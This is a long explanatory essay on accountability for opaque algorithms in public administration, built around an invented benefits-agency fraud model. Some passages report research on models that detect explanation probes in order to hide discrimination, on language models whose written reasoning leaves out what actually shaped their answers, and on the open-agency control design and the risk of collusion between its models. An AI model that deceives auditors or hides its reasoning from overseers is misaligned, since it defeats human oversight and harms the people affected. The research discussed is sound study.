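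Interpretable models are harder to build for images. Chen, Li and colleagues (2019), in *This Looks Like That*, built a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with typical examples, such as a particular wing or beak. It was up to 3.5 percentage points less accurate than comparable opaque networks. Opaque language models can do things with long, free-form text that no list of readable rules can.

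The fraud model works on structured data, so the agency would struggle to show that it needs an opaque one. Suppose an interpretable model also flagged 600 claims but caught 290 frauds instead of 300. The agency would miss ten more frauds a month and investigate ten more honest people, but it could tell all 600 claimants why it had flagged them. A legislature could reasonably accept or reject that trade-off, but only if the agency has tested an interpretable alternative.

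A readable model can still be a bad one. The three rules treat young men more harshly because of their age and sex, and a defendant who understands the rules may object more strongly as a result. Models also become harder to interpret as they grow, because nobody can keep several hundred small contributions in mind at once. Fraudsters can also read simple rules as easily as honest claimants can. De Laat's compromise, which gives overseers full access and the person affected an explanation, reduces the risk that fraudsters will exploit the rules but does not remove it.

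### Explaining an opaque model afterwards

An agency that wants to keep an opaque model can use a separate method to explain its outputs. Two of the best-known such methods require only running the model on altered data, so the agency could use them even if its supplier kept the code secret.

Suppose the fraud model gives each claim a score between 0 and 1 and flags those that score 0.5 or more. The claimant has recently moved house and has a new bank account, and her claim scores 0.80. The agency changes these two facts in her file, first one at a time and then together, and leaves the rest as it is.

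| Version of her claim | Model's score | Weight | Simple model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent move, new account (her actual claim) | 0.80 | 1 | 0.76 |
| Recent move, old account | 0.40 | 1/2 | 0.48 |
| No recent move, new account | 0.30 | 1/2 | 0.38 |
| No recent move, old account | 0.26 | 1/4 | 0.10 |

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, fits a simple model to the opaque one in the neighbourhood of a single case. It looks for the simple model *g* that does the following:

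minimise Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

*f* is the opaque model, *z* is an altered version of the case, and π(z) is a weight that is larger for versions closer to the original. The first part adds up the weighted squared differences between the two models' outputs. Ω(g) penalizes complexity, which keeps the simple model, *g*, short enough to read. The penalty makes no difference in this example, where *g* has only two facts to use.

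With the weights in the table, the best simple model starts at 0.10, adds 0.38 for a recent move and adds 0.28 for a new account. The agency could therefore tell the claimant that both facts raised her score and that the move mattered more.

A counterfactual explanation answers a more practical question, namely what would have had to be different for her to escape the flag. It looks for the altered case *x′* that is closest to her actual case *x*:

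minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) < 0.5

The distance *d* can be the number of facts changed. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2018) proposed these explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* and combined the two requirements into one expression, λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′), where *y′* is the target score. A computer raises λ until the altered case's score is close enough to *y′*. The claimant would have scored 0.40 with an older account and 0.30 without the move, so either change alone would have spared her the flag.

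### Unstable, deceptive or beside the point

LIME's explanation depends on choices the claimant never sees. If the agency gave all four versions equal weight, the move's contribution would fall from 0.38 to 0.32 and the new account's from 0.28 to 0.22. Neither set of weights is the correct one. When there are more facts to vary, LIME usually draws altered cases at random, so running it twice can produce different explanations of the same decision.

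The simple model also leaves out how the facts interact. A new account adds 0.40 to the score of someone who has recently moved, but only 0.04 to the score of someone who has not. The figure of 0.28 is a compromise between the two and is accurate for neither person. A claimant who wanted to argue that the opaque model treats people who have recently moved unfairly would need to know about this interaction.

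A supplier can also exploit these methods on purpose. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack and colleagues (2020) tested LIME and a second method, SHAP, which divides a model's output among the facts that went into it. Both methods query the model with artificial cases, which often look unlike real ones. The researchers built models that discriminated by race or sex on real cases but detected the artificial ones and applied a harmless rule to them, so the explanations pointed to harmless facts. An agency whose supplier keeps its model secret cannot rule out this trick with the explanation method alone, and would need to compare the model's results across groups of real people.

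Counterfactuals are harder to fake in this way, because the agency can rerun the system with the suggested change and see whether the output differs. Pamuk objects that a correct counterfactual lets the claimant change the outcome but reveals little about the reasons, so she has to take it on authority. It also gives the state power over her. Pamuk imagines a child protection system that tells parents what they must do to keep a child. Parents could hardly refuse, even if the advice was to move house and nobody could say why that would make the child safer.

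Someone must also choose which counterfactual to offer. The claimant could have avoided the flag by keeping her old bank account or by not moving, and an agency that mentions only the account influences what she does next. Pamuk notes that some of the best-performing methods produce only one counterfactual. Officials who select the one they think is best for the claimant risk paternalism. If software selects it by a technical measure, nobody may have considered her interests.

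The deepest difficulty is that an accurate explanation may still not justify the decision. The model may have flagged the claimant because she moved house and opened a bank account, but honest people do both, and neither fact shows that she lied on her form. Pamuk's example is "Catch and Revoke", a policy under which the US State Department uses AI to search foreign students' social media for support for designated terrorist groups. A student might learn from a counterfactual explanation that she would have kept her visa if she had deleted a slogan. That would not establish whether the government was entitled to revoke it, and other students would learn to keep quiet.

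An explanation of this kind can still be useful to the claimant. If she has not moved, she learns from it that the agency's data are wrong. It can also reveal a reason that the agency should not use, such as her nationality. But explaining the flag does not justify refusing her claim. The justification has to come from the rules on entitlement and from evidence that she broke them.

### Reasons written by a language model

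A language model asked to assess a claim can write what looks like an official's reasons, citing a missing tenancy agreement and the rule that requires one. Researchers have tested whether such explanations match the process that produced the answer.

For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at the AI developer Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint to the answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's did so in 39%. In the remaining cases, someone reading the reasoning would have seen no sign of the hint that changed the answer.

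Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) examined how a model added 36 and 59. One set of internal pathways estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, its answer described carrying the one, the method taught in schools. That method also gives 95, but the model had not used it.

Unfaithful reasons are less common when nobody plants a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested models on pairs of questions such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. A model that answers yes to both, with an argument each time, cannot be giving its real grounds in both cases. This happened in 13% of pairs for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length first. Developers have since released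 much stronger models, so these percentages are a poor guide to how often current models do this, but they show that a fluent explanation needs checking against the model's behaviour.

If the benefits agency's letter cites the missing tenancy agreement, staff could check that reason by adding an agreement to the file and running the model again. If the recommendation stays the same, that suggests the missing agreement did not decide the matter, or at least not by itself.

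A letter drafted by a language model could still commit the agency to a reason, as a caseworker's answer to a tribunal does, provided that an official adopts the reason and the agency withdraws the refusal if the claimant successfully challenges that reason. Being told the reason does not help her if the agency generates a new one after each successful challenge.

### Justifying the system instead

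Some critics think the demand for individual explanations is misdirected. The Knight Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* argues that the right to explanation has recast accountability as mainly a matter of individual rights. In theory, a supplier can satisfy such a right without disclosing its trade secrets, while the public learns little about what the government is doing.

Pamuk proposes a "system-level justification", in which officials defend the system as a whole before the public. They would have to explain why they set it up, what they told it to optimise, how well the training achieved this, and who gained and lost as a result. The head of the benefits agency could explain much of this to her committee without anyone looking inside the model. Unlike Coglianese and Lehr, who ask mainly what courts require, Pamuk wants citizens to judge the explanations by political standards, including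 standards the law does not impose.

Pamuk's best example is the formula that the British government used to predict A-level grades, which decide university places, when the pandemic cancelled the exams in 2020. Almost 40% of students received lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools suffered most. Such a student would have learned from a counterfactual that she needed to work harder or rank higher in her school. The public instead learned that officials had designed the formula to limit grade inflation by using each school's past results, and could see which students that choice had harmed. Protests followed, and the head of the exam regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant left their posts. Pamuk points out that the formula appears to have broken no rule on due process or discrimination, so it would have passed a purely legal test.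 She acknowledges that it did not use machine learning, which made it much easier to explain than the systems she is concerned with.

Technical openness alone may not produce this kind of debate. Officials in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, published much about the model that helps their staff screen reports of child abuse and neglect, and commissioned outside evaluations. Researchers then disagreed about whether the model was biased. According to Pamuk, the officials never publicly justified the choices behind the model to the families it affected most.

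A system-level justification is more useful than LIME for deciding whether the agency should use the fraud model. It cannot replace the reasons for a particular refusal, because a policy that is fair overall can still produce a wrong decision in one case. The claimant may accept that the agency balanced missed frauds against false flags sensibly, and still need to show that she is one of the 300 honest people it flagged that month.

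## The view that the whole process must be open to review

Suppose the benefits agency replaced its opaque fraud model with one anybody could read, and that a recent change of address still raised a claim's score. When caseworkers doubt a flagged claim, they write to ask for a tenancy agreement, and the agency refuses the claim if nothing arrives within 14 days. The letters go to the last address the agency has verified, which is often the old one if the claimant has just moved.

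Suppose also that caseworkers refuse all 300 fraudulent claims the model flags each month, and that 40 of the 300 honest claimants it flags lose their money because the letter never reached them. The agency then records 340 frauds among 600 flagged claims, so the model appears to be right about 57% of them instead of 50%. If the supplier retrains the model on those records, moving house will look even more like a sign of fraud.

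Nobody in this example broke a rule, and no part malfunctioned. A reviewer who read the model would see that it gives weight to recent moves, which the agency's own records would seem to justify. The reviewer would find the fault by comparing the refusals with the returned post, without opening the model. People who want the whole process open to review therefore think that seeing inside the model is neither sufficient nor necessary. They want a forum to be able to examine how people, records, incentives and software together lead to a refusal.

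### Four barriers from 1996

In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that as institutions came to rely on computers, fewer people would step forward to answer for harm. She described four barriers to accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), by Cooper, Laufer and colleagues including Nissenbaum, applies them to machine learning.

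The first is the problem of many hands, which Bovens found in public bodies and Nissenbaum found in software, where separate teams write modules that depend on other people's programs and hardware. Machine learning involves even more people, because different ones may frame the problem, collect the data, choose among trained versions and monitor the result. They often start from a general-purpose model that another company trained. If the finished system harms someone, that company and the firm that adapted its model can blame each other. Cooper and colleagues nevertheless regard tracing such harms as a solvable technical problem.

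Nissenbaum's second barrier is the habit of treating "bugs" as a natural hazard of software. The excuse is more plausible for a learned model, because every statistical model makes some mistakes. If a model detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy, its developers can describe each missed tumour as an expected error. The benefits agency could likewise say it always knew half the flags would be wrong. But somebody accepted this error rate and decided what should happen to the people it affected.

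The third barrier is blaming the computer, which Nissenbaum compares to blaming the bullet for a shooting. The company that makes COMPAS, the risk-scoring program used on Eric Loomis, offered a mathematical version of this defence. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had rated black people as medium or high risk more than twice as often as white people. The company replied that black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. When two groups reoffend at different rates, a score generally cannot be fair in both senses, but the company still chose which kind of fairness to provide.

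Finally, companies claim ownership of software and data while disclaiming liability for any harm these cause, often in licence terms that few people read. They also cite trade secrecy to keep independent auditors out. Some blame the user, as Cooper and colleagues say happened after accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot.

Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability for programs made of explicit rules, which an expert could read. Making a fraud model readable would therefore remove none of them.

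### Looking across the system

*Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2016) lists ten limits of transparency, four of which matter most to the agency. One is that people can see a system without understanding it. When Google's photo software labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas, its engineers had complete access to it and still could not say exactly where the problem was. Another is that systems change over time, so a model's published code and data show only one version. A claimant refused in March needs the version that was running in March.

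Disclosure can also hide information. An organisation that must share its records can print them and leave the other side to search through hundreds of reams of paper. Transparency may also have no effect on people who can tolerate exposure. Ananny and Crawford give the example of data brokers, who have so far stayed in business despite calls for openness. They recommend examining how the people and software across a system affect one another, instead of only looking inside one part.

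Some people who want to audit the whole system think the model must be open too. Gursoy and Kakadiaris (2022), in *System Cards for AI-Based Automated Decision Systems*, propose a checklist of 56 criteria covering data, model, code and the wider system. They call explainability and interpretability indispensable, partly because both help people find and correct mistakes.

Which side is right depends on where the mistake is. The agency can find the lost letters without inspecting the model. But the earlier claimant scored 0.80 because the model gives heavy weight to a recent move combined with a new bank account, and her file would contain only the score. An auditor could discover the problem by comparing error rates for people with both features, but would have to think to check that combination. The problem would be obvious in a readable model. If the agency refuses a claim on the score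 alone, reviewing the rest of the process won't supply the missing reason.

### Records from purchase to audit

*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) sets out the most detailed plan for opening the whole process to review. The plan draws on English administrative law, under which judges generally consider whether an official reached a decision properly, not whether it was right. Officials may take advice but may not hand the decision over entirely. They must consider relevant facts and ignore irrelevant ones. A court can check much of this by examining which factors the designers chose, what data staff entered and how staff used the output. English law imposes no general duty to give reasons, although withholding them can be unlawful when a decision has serious consequences. The approach therefore requires less of the model itself than the French and Italian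 rulings do.

Cobbe and colleagues add "unwitting opacity" to Burrell's three sources of opacity. It arises when the people running a system don't think to record something that a forum will later need, such as which letters came back. To address this, they propose keeping selected records at four stages of the process.

At the first stage, commissioning, managers should record what the system is for, why the agency needs it and what it will replace, and should keep the relevant board minutes and consultants' reports. They should also record who assessed its likely effects, what risks that person found and what the agency changed as a result. They should keep the tender, the contract and the acceptance test results, and the contract should let the agency audit the supplier or compel it to provide information. In Australia, an applicant could not find out how an automated system had calculated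 rental subsidies because a third party owned it.

When building a model, developers should record where the data came from, how they filled gaps in it and what they used as a stand-in for anything they could not measure. A poor stand-in can do a great deal of damage. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, describe an American healthcare model that used past spending to measure how ill patients were. Because Black patients had spent less on care for equivalent conditions, the model underestimated their needs. The benefits agency's stand-in for fraud is a refused claim, and an auditor who saw this recorded would have reason to ask why claims were refused. Developers should also record the methods they tried and abandoned, the settings they used, the test results and the definition of fairness they adopted.

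Once the system is making decisions, the agency needs to keep its manuals and training materials, the model's input and output in each case, and a record of what the caseworker saw and did. Cobbe and colleagues insist on recording what happens in practice, because it tends to differ from the manual. After the decision, the agency should also record how it told the claimant, what action followed, and whether later checks found bias across many cases.

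The last stage is investigation. For each audit, the agency should record why and how it took place, what the auditors found and what changed afterwards. It should also record what information it disclosed, to whom, when and on what legal basis.

Reviewing the whole process does not require recording everything. Cobbe and colleagues want records that are relevant to the forum, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible. A tribunal, for example, needs the history of one claim, while a legislative committee needs error rates. Detailed logs about people on low incomes also put those people at risk, since the police might take an interest in the logs or someone might leak them.

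### The log of one flagged claim

For the claimant who had recently moved house and opened a new bank account, a sufficient log entry might look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | No. 4417, received 2 March |
| Model | Version 3.2, in use since 10 January; flags scores of 0.50 or more |
| Data used | Recent move: yes (claim form). New account: yes (bank check). Other inputs attached |
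| Output | 0.80, flagged |
| Shown to caseworker | The flag, without score or explanation |
| First review | Officer 27, 3 March, 11:02 to 11:09; read claim form and bank statement |
| Action | Asked for tenancy agreement; letter posted 4 March to last verified address |
| Exceptional event | Letter returned undelivered 12 March; logged by post room |
| Shown at decision | "No reply received" |
| Decision | Refused 19 March by officer 31 for lack of a tenancy agreement, under rule 12 |
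| Notice | Posted 20 March to the same address |
| Later events | Claimant appealed 6 April and supplied the agreement; refusal reversed 24 April; training record changed from "fraud" to "honest" |

A tribunal could see what went wrong without knowing why the model gave the claim 0.80. The post room knew the letter had come back, but officer 31 did not. The entry also contains facts that might matter in another case, such as the seven minutes officer 27 spent on the file. Correcting the training record keeps the mistake out of the next version of the model.

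The entry has limits. The mistake came to light only through an appeal, and the refusal notice also went to the old address, so many people in her position would never have appealed in time. To find the other 39 cases, someone has to search the logs for refusals that followed a returned letter. An agency could also tamper with an entry afterwards, although technical measures can make that detectable.

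### Tracing a refusal back to a choice

The log records that officer 31 applied rule 12, but not who wrote the rule or why. Kroll argued in 2018 that institutions can explain their choice of an opaque model, and in 2021 proposed traceability as a principle. Kroll and colleagues call a system traceable if people can track its design and behaviour back to requirements or decisions made in developing, managing or operating it. They consider traceability stronger than transparency because it ties each piece of information to a purpose, such as investigating a failure.

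In the agency's case, an investigator might trace the 14-day limit to an operations manager who wanted to clear a backlog, and the choice of address to a project board that decided against connecting two databases. A forum could then question the manager and the board. Makers of aircraft and medical devices already trace requirements this way. Most software developers have an automatic history of every code change, but they record their reasons for changing a system's goals haphazardly, if at all.

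Kroll and colleagues warn that documentation can become one of the "expensive but meaningless rituals" that the accounting scholar Michael Power found in auditing. They think it helps only if staff use it to work through decisions as they make them. A form that staff fill in the week before an audit is weak evidence of how they made their decisions.

### Safety as a control problem

Engineers who study accidents have a method for finding faults in how the parts of a system interact. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, treats safety as a control problem. A controller is a person or device that acts on a process to keep it within constraints. To do so, it needs feedback about the state of the process and a reasonably accurate model of how the process works. Accidents can happen when a constraint is missing, when the controller acts wrongly or too late, or when feedback never arrives.

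In the benefits agency, the controlled process is the handling of claims. Caseworkers control individual claims, the head of the agency controls the caseworkers' rules and the model's threshold, and the legislature controls the agency. One constraint should have been that nobody loses money for ignoring a letter they never received, but the agency had no such constraint. Returned post was the feedback that would have revealed this, but it never got past the post room. The head of the agency also had a wrong picture of the process, because she believed that the model was right 57% of the time.

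This analysis suggests repairs that have little to do with the model. The software could block a refusal for lack of documents until someone confirms that the claimant received the request. Kroll and colleagues quote a similar safety principle from 1915, that a machine should not run until the worker has performed any act essential to safety. The agency could also send a monthly count of returned letters to the person who sets the deadline.

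Kroll and colleagues draw on several industrial disasters to argue that testing each component is not enough. Boeing told regulators that a subsystem of its 737 MAX-8 was safe because it had performed well in a military tanker. The subsystem worked differently in the new aircraft, Boeing did not tell the pilots about key differences, and fatal crashes followed. An agency that buys a fraud model because it worked elsewhere is relying on the same kind of evidence. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a few engineers repeatedly warned against launching in the cold. NASA and its contractor had this information, but the launch went ahead.

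The comparison with disasters is weak because wrongful refusals are harder to notice than an explosion. An explosion is obvious and gets investigated, but the 40 claimants lose their money separately, and on paper each refusal looks like a prevented fraud. A benefits agency therefore has to search for wrongful refusals, for example by rechecking a random sample of all refusals.

### Opaque models in separate roles

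A similar idea has appeared in research on AI safety, which aims to keep powerful AI systems under human control. In 2023, Eric Drexler proposed the "open agency" as an alternative to the single agent that researchers in that field often imagine, which forms its own plans, perhaps in secret, and carries them out. In an open agency, some models generate several possible plans, others criticise and compare them, and others carry out limited tasks with fixed budgets and deadlines. People set the goals and guide the choice of plans, and further monitoring leads to revisions.

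A large opaque model could fill any of the roles Drexler describes. People can inspect whatever passes between the roles. A plan must be written so that whoever carries it out can follow it, and reviewers can reject one that is poorly explained. In the benefits agency, one model might propose asking the claimant for a tenancy agreement, a second might flag that she has moved, and an official might approve a letter to her new address. A third system would have permission only to send that letter.

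A model's written explanation of its reasoning may leave out what produced the answer, as Anthropic's experiments showed. A written plan may not reveal why a model proposed it either, but the system that carries it out follows the text, so reviewers can judge what the plan would do without knowing the reasons behind it. They may still fail to foresee its consequences.

Separating the roles helps only to the extent that the parts are independent. One reader of *The Open Agency Model* objected that nothing in the design rules out collusion between the models. A more ordinary danger is that the proposer and the critic come from the same supplier, were trained on the same data and fail to catch the same problems. Critics of the design also doubt that it divides the difficulty evenly between the roles. If the planning model needs most of the intelligence, most of the risk may be there too. Drexler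 was writing when language models mainly produced text on request. Developers have since built many systems that plan and act in one continuous process, which he advised against.

### Records that nobody acts on

Critics of this approach can point out that records do not hold anyone to account. Drawing on fieldwork on eight models in government and the analytics industry, Kemper and Kolkman conclude that nobody can hold algorithms accountable without a critical audience. Even an informed audience may do nothing about a problem. Silicon Valley Bank's risk department ran a test and found that the bank was vulnerable to rising interest rates. The bank responded by changing core assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, and the resulting run destroyed it.

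Cobbe and colleagues accept the point, writing that even useful transparency will "only go so far without substantive accountability and control mechanisms". But they argue that records are just as necessary as a powerful forum. Even a committee that could dismiss the head of the agency would have no grounds for doing so if nobody had kept the returned letters.

One way to connect the two is to decide in advance what a bad result will trigger. Kroll and colleagues describe how engineers at large internet companies use an "error budget" for this, which limits how much failure a service may have. Once a service exceeds the limit, the company delays new features. Managers can often override the rule, but doing so is deliberately burdensome and leads to an inquiry. A legislature could require the benefits agency to recheck 50 refusals a month and to stop refusing claims for missing documents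 if more than 5% prove wrong. With 40 wrongful refusals in 340, a typical sample would contain about six, or 12%, so the agency would have to stop refusing claims on that ground.

Someone outside the benefits agency would probably have to set the limit, because the agency, unlike an internet company, does not lose customers when its service fails.

### When everyone had a part in it

If the whole arrangement is at fault, each person in it has an excuse. Officer 31 saw no reply and applied the rule. The operations manager set a deadline that would have been reasonable if the letters had arrived. The supplier trained its model on the data it was given. People can then say "the system failed" to avoid blame, just as they can say "the computer did it". Safety engineers may make this worse because they prefer to investigate failures without blaming individuals, but accountability in Bovens's sense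 includes the possibility of consequences.

Kroll and colleagues report that organisations with strong safety records spread safety duties widely but assign accountability for decisions clearly. The agency could do the same by protecting the post-room clerk who reports a problem and requiring the manager to defend the deadline. Assigning each part to somebody would not have been enough here, because the fault lay in how the letters, the deadline and the training data were connected. One senior official has to answer for how the parts work together, including parts she did not design and cannot inspect.

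Cooper and colleagues suggest strict liability for some harms, under which whoever is best placed to prevent a harm pays for it even if nobody can prove fault. The agency would then compensate all 40 claimants without a dispute about whose mistake it was, and would have a financial reason to look for undelivered letters. But paying the claimants would not explain the refusals, so the official would still have to appear before the committee.

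## The view that a human reviewer keeps responsibility in place

The senior official appears before the committee only after claimants have lost their money. Officer 31 could have prevented one of those losses by asking, on 19 March, whether the letter had arrived. Supporters of human review want someone in that officer's position to examine every claim, with the power to reject the model's output and a duty to explain her decision afterwards. They can tolerate an opaque model because they think the decision and the responsibility for it stay with her.

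### What a person can take into account

One argument for the reviewer appeals to individual justice, the idea that whoever decides a case should assess it on its own merits, without comparing it with earlier cases or generalising from them. Binns (2022) argues in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* that only human judgement can meaningfully serve this idea. A model trained on past claims only generalises from them, however accurate it is.

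Suppose a claimant has fled a violent partner and left her tenancy agreement in a house she cannot go back to. The claim form has no box for this, and too few earlier claimants were in her position for the model to learn from them. A caseworker who reads her covering letter can see why the document is missing, accept a note from the refuge instead and approve the claim. If the caseworker refuses the claim, a tribunal can ask them how they interpreted the letter.

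Caseworkers also generalise. An officer who distrusts new bank accounts is applying a rule of thumb from earlier cases, perhaps without noticing. So the argument shows that a person can judge a case individually, which a model cannot, but not how often a person with a queue of files does so. Individual judgement also makes decisions somewhat less consistent, because a different officer might have insisted on the tenancy agreement.

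### Tracking and tracing

The idea of "meaningful human control" comes from a debate about autonomous weapons, in which critics feared a "responsibility gap" where a machine does harm and no human is responsible for it. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets out two conditions for such control. Under the tracking condition, the system must be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Under the tracing condition, every outcome must be traceable to at least one person who helped design or operate the system and who has a proper technical and moral understanding of it. A reviewer who signs off without that understanding does not meet the tracing condition.

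*Meaningful Human Control Over Autonomous Systems* also considers what its conditions imply outside the military, such as for self-driving cars, and they fit the benefits agency well. The agency failed the tracking condition when it refused the woman who had moved house. Its managers had a moral reason not to refuse honest people, and the returned letter was a relevant fact, but the system responded to neither. A caseworker who had seen the envelope could have corrected the refusal without knowing anything about the model.

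The tracing condition is harder to apply. The refusal can be traced to officer 31, who understood rule 12 but knew nothing about the letter, and to the project board that decided against connecting two databases. One person with enough understanding satisfies the condition, even if that person is not the reviewer. An agency might satisfy it through the head of its data team, which would bring the condition close to the view that the institution answers for the decision.

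### Four conditions for an effective reviewer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, concentrate on the reviewer herself. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and conclude that a person can do this only if she has all of the following:

- causal power, meaning that she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects;
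- epistemic access, meaning that she knows enough about the situation, including what could go wrong and what would prevent it;
- self-control, meaning that she can decide on a course of action and carry it out;
- fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to do what her role is for.

On their definition, anyone with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible. A reviewer is therefore effective when she is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. All of this comes in degrees, and several people can be responsible for the same outcome. But a caseworker who clearly lacks causal power, epistemic access or self-control is not responsible for a wrongful refusal, even if her name is on the letter.

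The caseworker has causal power if she can approve a flagged claim and her approval stands, but not if a supervisor routinely reverses her. In that case, approval is what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option". She cannot repair the model, but they suggest that for a tool that makes recommendations, it may be enough to disregard an output and report the problem to the supplier. The model's opacity does not prevent her from approving a claim, disregarding an output or reporting a problem.

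A reviewer's self-control depends mostly on her working conditions. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. A tired caseworker near the end of a long list of similar files has the same difficulty paying attention, whether or not anyone can understand how the model works.

Her intentions depend partly on what the agency rewards. An officer whose manager counts closed files has a reason to accept the model's output. Requiring a written report every time she overrides it can make this worse. Sterz and colleagues warn that reviewers may let a bad output stand if they think they could not explain rejecting it. An opaque model adds to the pressure, because the officer would have to argue against a flag without knowing what it was based on.

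Opacity does most damage to epistemic access, though it need not remove it. Sterz and colleagues require only enough knowledge to achieve the purpose. To decide whether a claimant has undeclared income, the caseworker needs bank statements, and the model's inner workings would not help her. She can also know that half of all flags are wrong, but she cannot know how the flag relates to the other evidence in the file. A new bank account may be a warning sign among claims in general, but among flagged claims it may be almost as common in honest cases as in fraudulent ones, because it helped to get them flagged. If she treats the new account as independent confirmation of the flag, she counts the same fact twice.

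How much the reviewer can know also depends partly on staffing, and a forum can ask the head of the agency to defend the agency's decision about it. If the reviewer spends seven minutes on each of the 600 claims flagged each month, as officer 27 did on one of them, the work takes 70 hours, about half a full-time job. At half an hour each, it takes 300 hours, or two full-time jobs.

This research gives some support to DWP's practice of hiding the risk rating from staff. Sterz and colleagues report that people who see a score first tend to notice the facts that agree with it, and that one remedy is to show the output only after they have formed their own view. But an employee who does not know that a model picked the case can judge only that case, and cannot notice if the model repeatedly selects the wrong people.

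### What European law requires

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must provide suitable safeguards.

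Article 22 would seem not to apply to the invented agency, because a caseworker decides every flagged claim. It would apply if her review were nominal, meaning that she approved outputs without the time, information or authority to reject them. European data protection authorities say that a token gesture does not count as human involvement, and courts have had to decide how much involvement is enough.

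Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes human oversight compulsory for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the arrangements must enable the reviewer to:

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies;
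- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene or stop the system safely.

Under Article 26, the deployer must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This list does not require the reviewer to know every detail of how the model works, so a supplier could comply with an opaque model. Sterz and colleagues also point out that Article 14(4) requires an understanding of the output but does not mention the input. A caseworker might therefore meet these requirements and still miss that the model used an old address.

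These duties do not yet apply. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that amendments had postponed the high-risk rules. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by their use, including those that assess eligibility for public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

### Reviewers at several levels

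A single caseworker could meet all four of Sterz and colleagues' conditions and still not see that the model flags honest people in group A twice as often as those in group B. Gaube, Langer and colleagues respond to this kind of problem in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) by spreading oversight over several groups of people. Their framework, which came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, separates the task from its oversight. The task layer consists of the work, the AI system, its users and the organisation around them. The oversight layer has its own staff, tools and rules, and divides into at least three kinds of oversight.

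| Kind of oversight | In the benefits agency | Possible intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | A caseworker checks one flagged claim | Approve the claim despite the flag |
| Systemic | An analyst compares error rates for groups A and B | Retrain the model or change its threshold |
| Compliance | A legal officer checks whether refusals meet the agency's duties | Order the agency to stop using the flag for some claims |

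People at each level monitor what is happening, assess the risk, decide and intervene, then check the effect and start again. Monitoring works only if the right information reaches the overseer, she notices it and she interprets it correctly. In the case of the returned letter, the information never reached her. Intervention requires a feasible action and someone with the authority, skill and willingness to take it. Overseers can also pass a problem to another level, as when a caseworker who has seen several wrong flags of the same kind reports them to the analyst.

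Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, filling it in revealed that two official overseers might each leave a problem to the other. This shows that filling in the template can expose confusion about who is responsible, but not that organisations that use it make fewer mistakes.

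The framework also changes the view it is meant to support, because analysts and compliance officers share the job and responsibility no longer rests on one person who makes the final decision. The arrangement resembles Cobbe and colleagues' reviewable process, with a named person assigned to act on each set of records.

### The reviewer as an alibi

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by automated means, as Article 22 does. Fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green objects that these policies depend on people being able to oversee algorithms, when most of the research he reviews suggests people cannot do so reliably.

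He also thinks the policies do harm by making poor systems look acceptable. An agency can praise a model for outperforming its staff, then answer criticism of the model by pointing to the staff who check it. Austria's employment service, for example, defended its algorithm for sorting job seekers as objective and precise, but called it just a "second opinion" when people raised concerns.

Green finds a similar contradiction in the Loomis case. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a COMPAS score to inform a sentence but not determine it, and upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. There is no point in using scores that never change a sentence, since they can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences. The judge's discretion also does not make the scores more accurate.

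Green argues that in some cases even a perfect reviewer would only make an unjust system run more smoothly. He therefore proposes "institutional oversight", which would require an agency to justify a model in writing before adopting it. The proposal would rule out some uses altogether. For the rest, the agency would have to consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the model is, and show by experiment that people can oversee it. Green suggests testing members of the public first, because that is quick and cheap, and then the officials who will do the job. An elected body or the public would then review the agency's written justification and decide whether to approve it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires its departments to get the city council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

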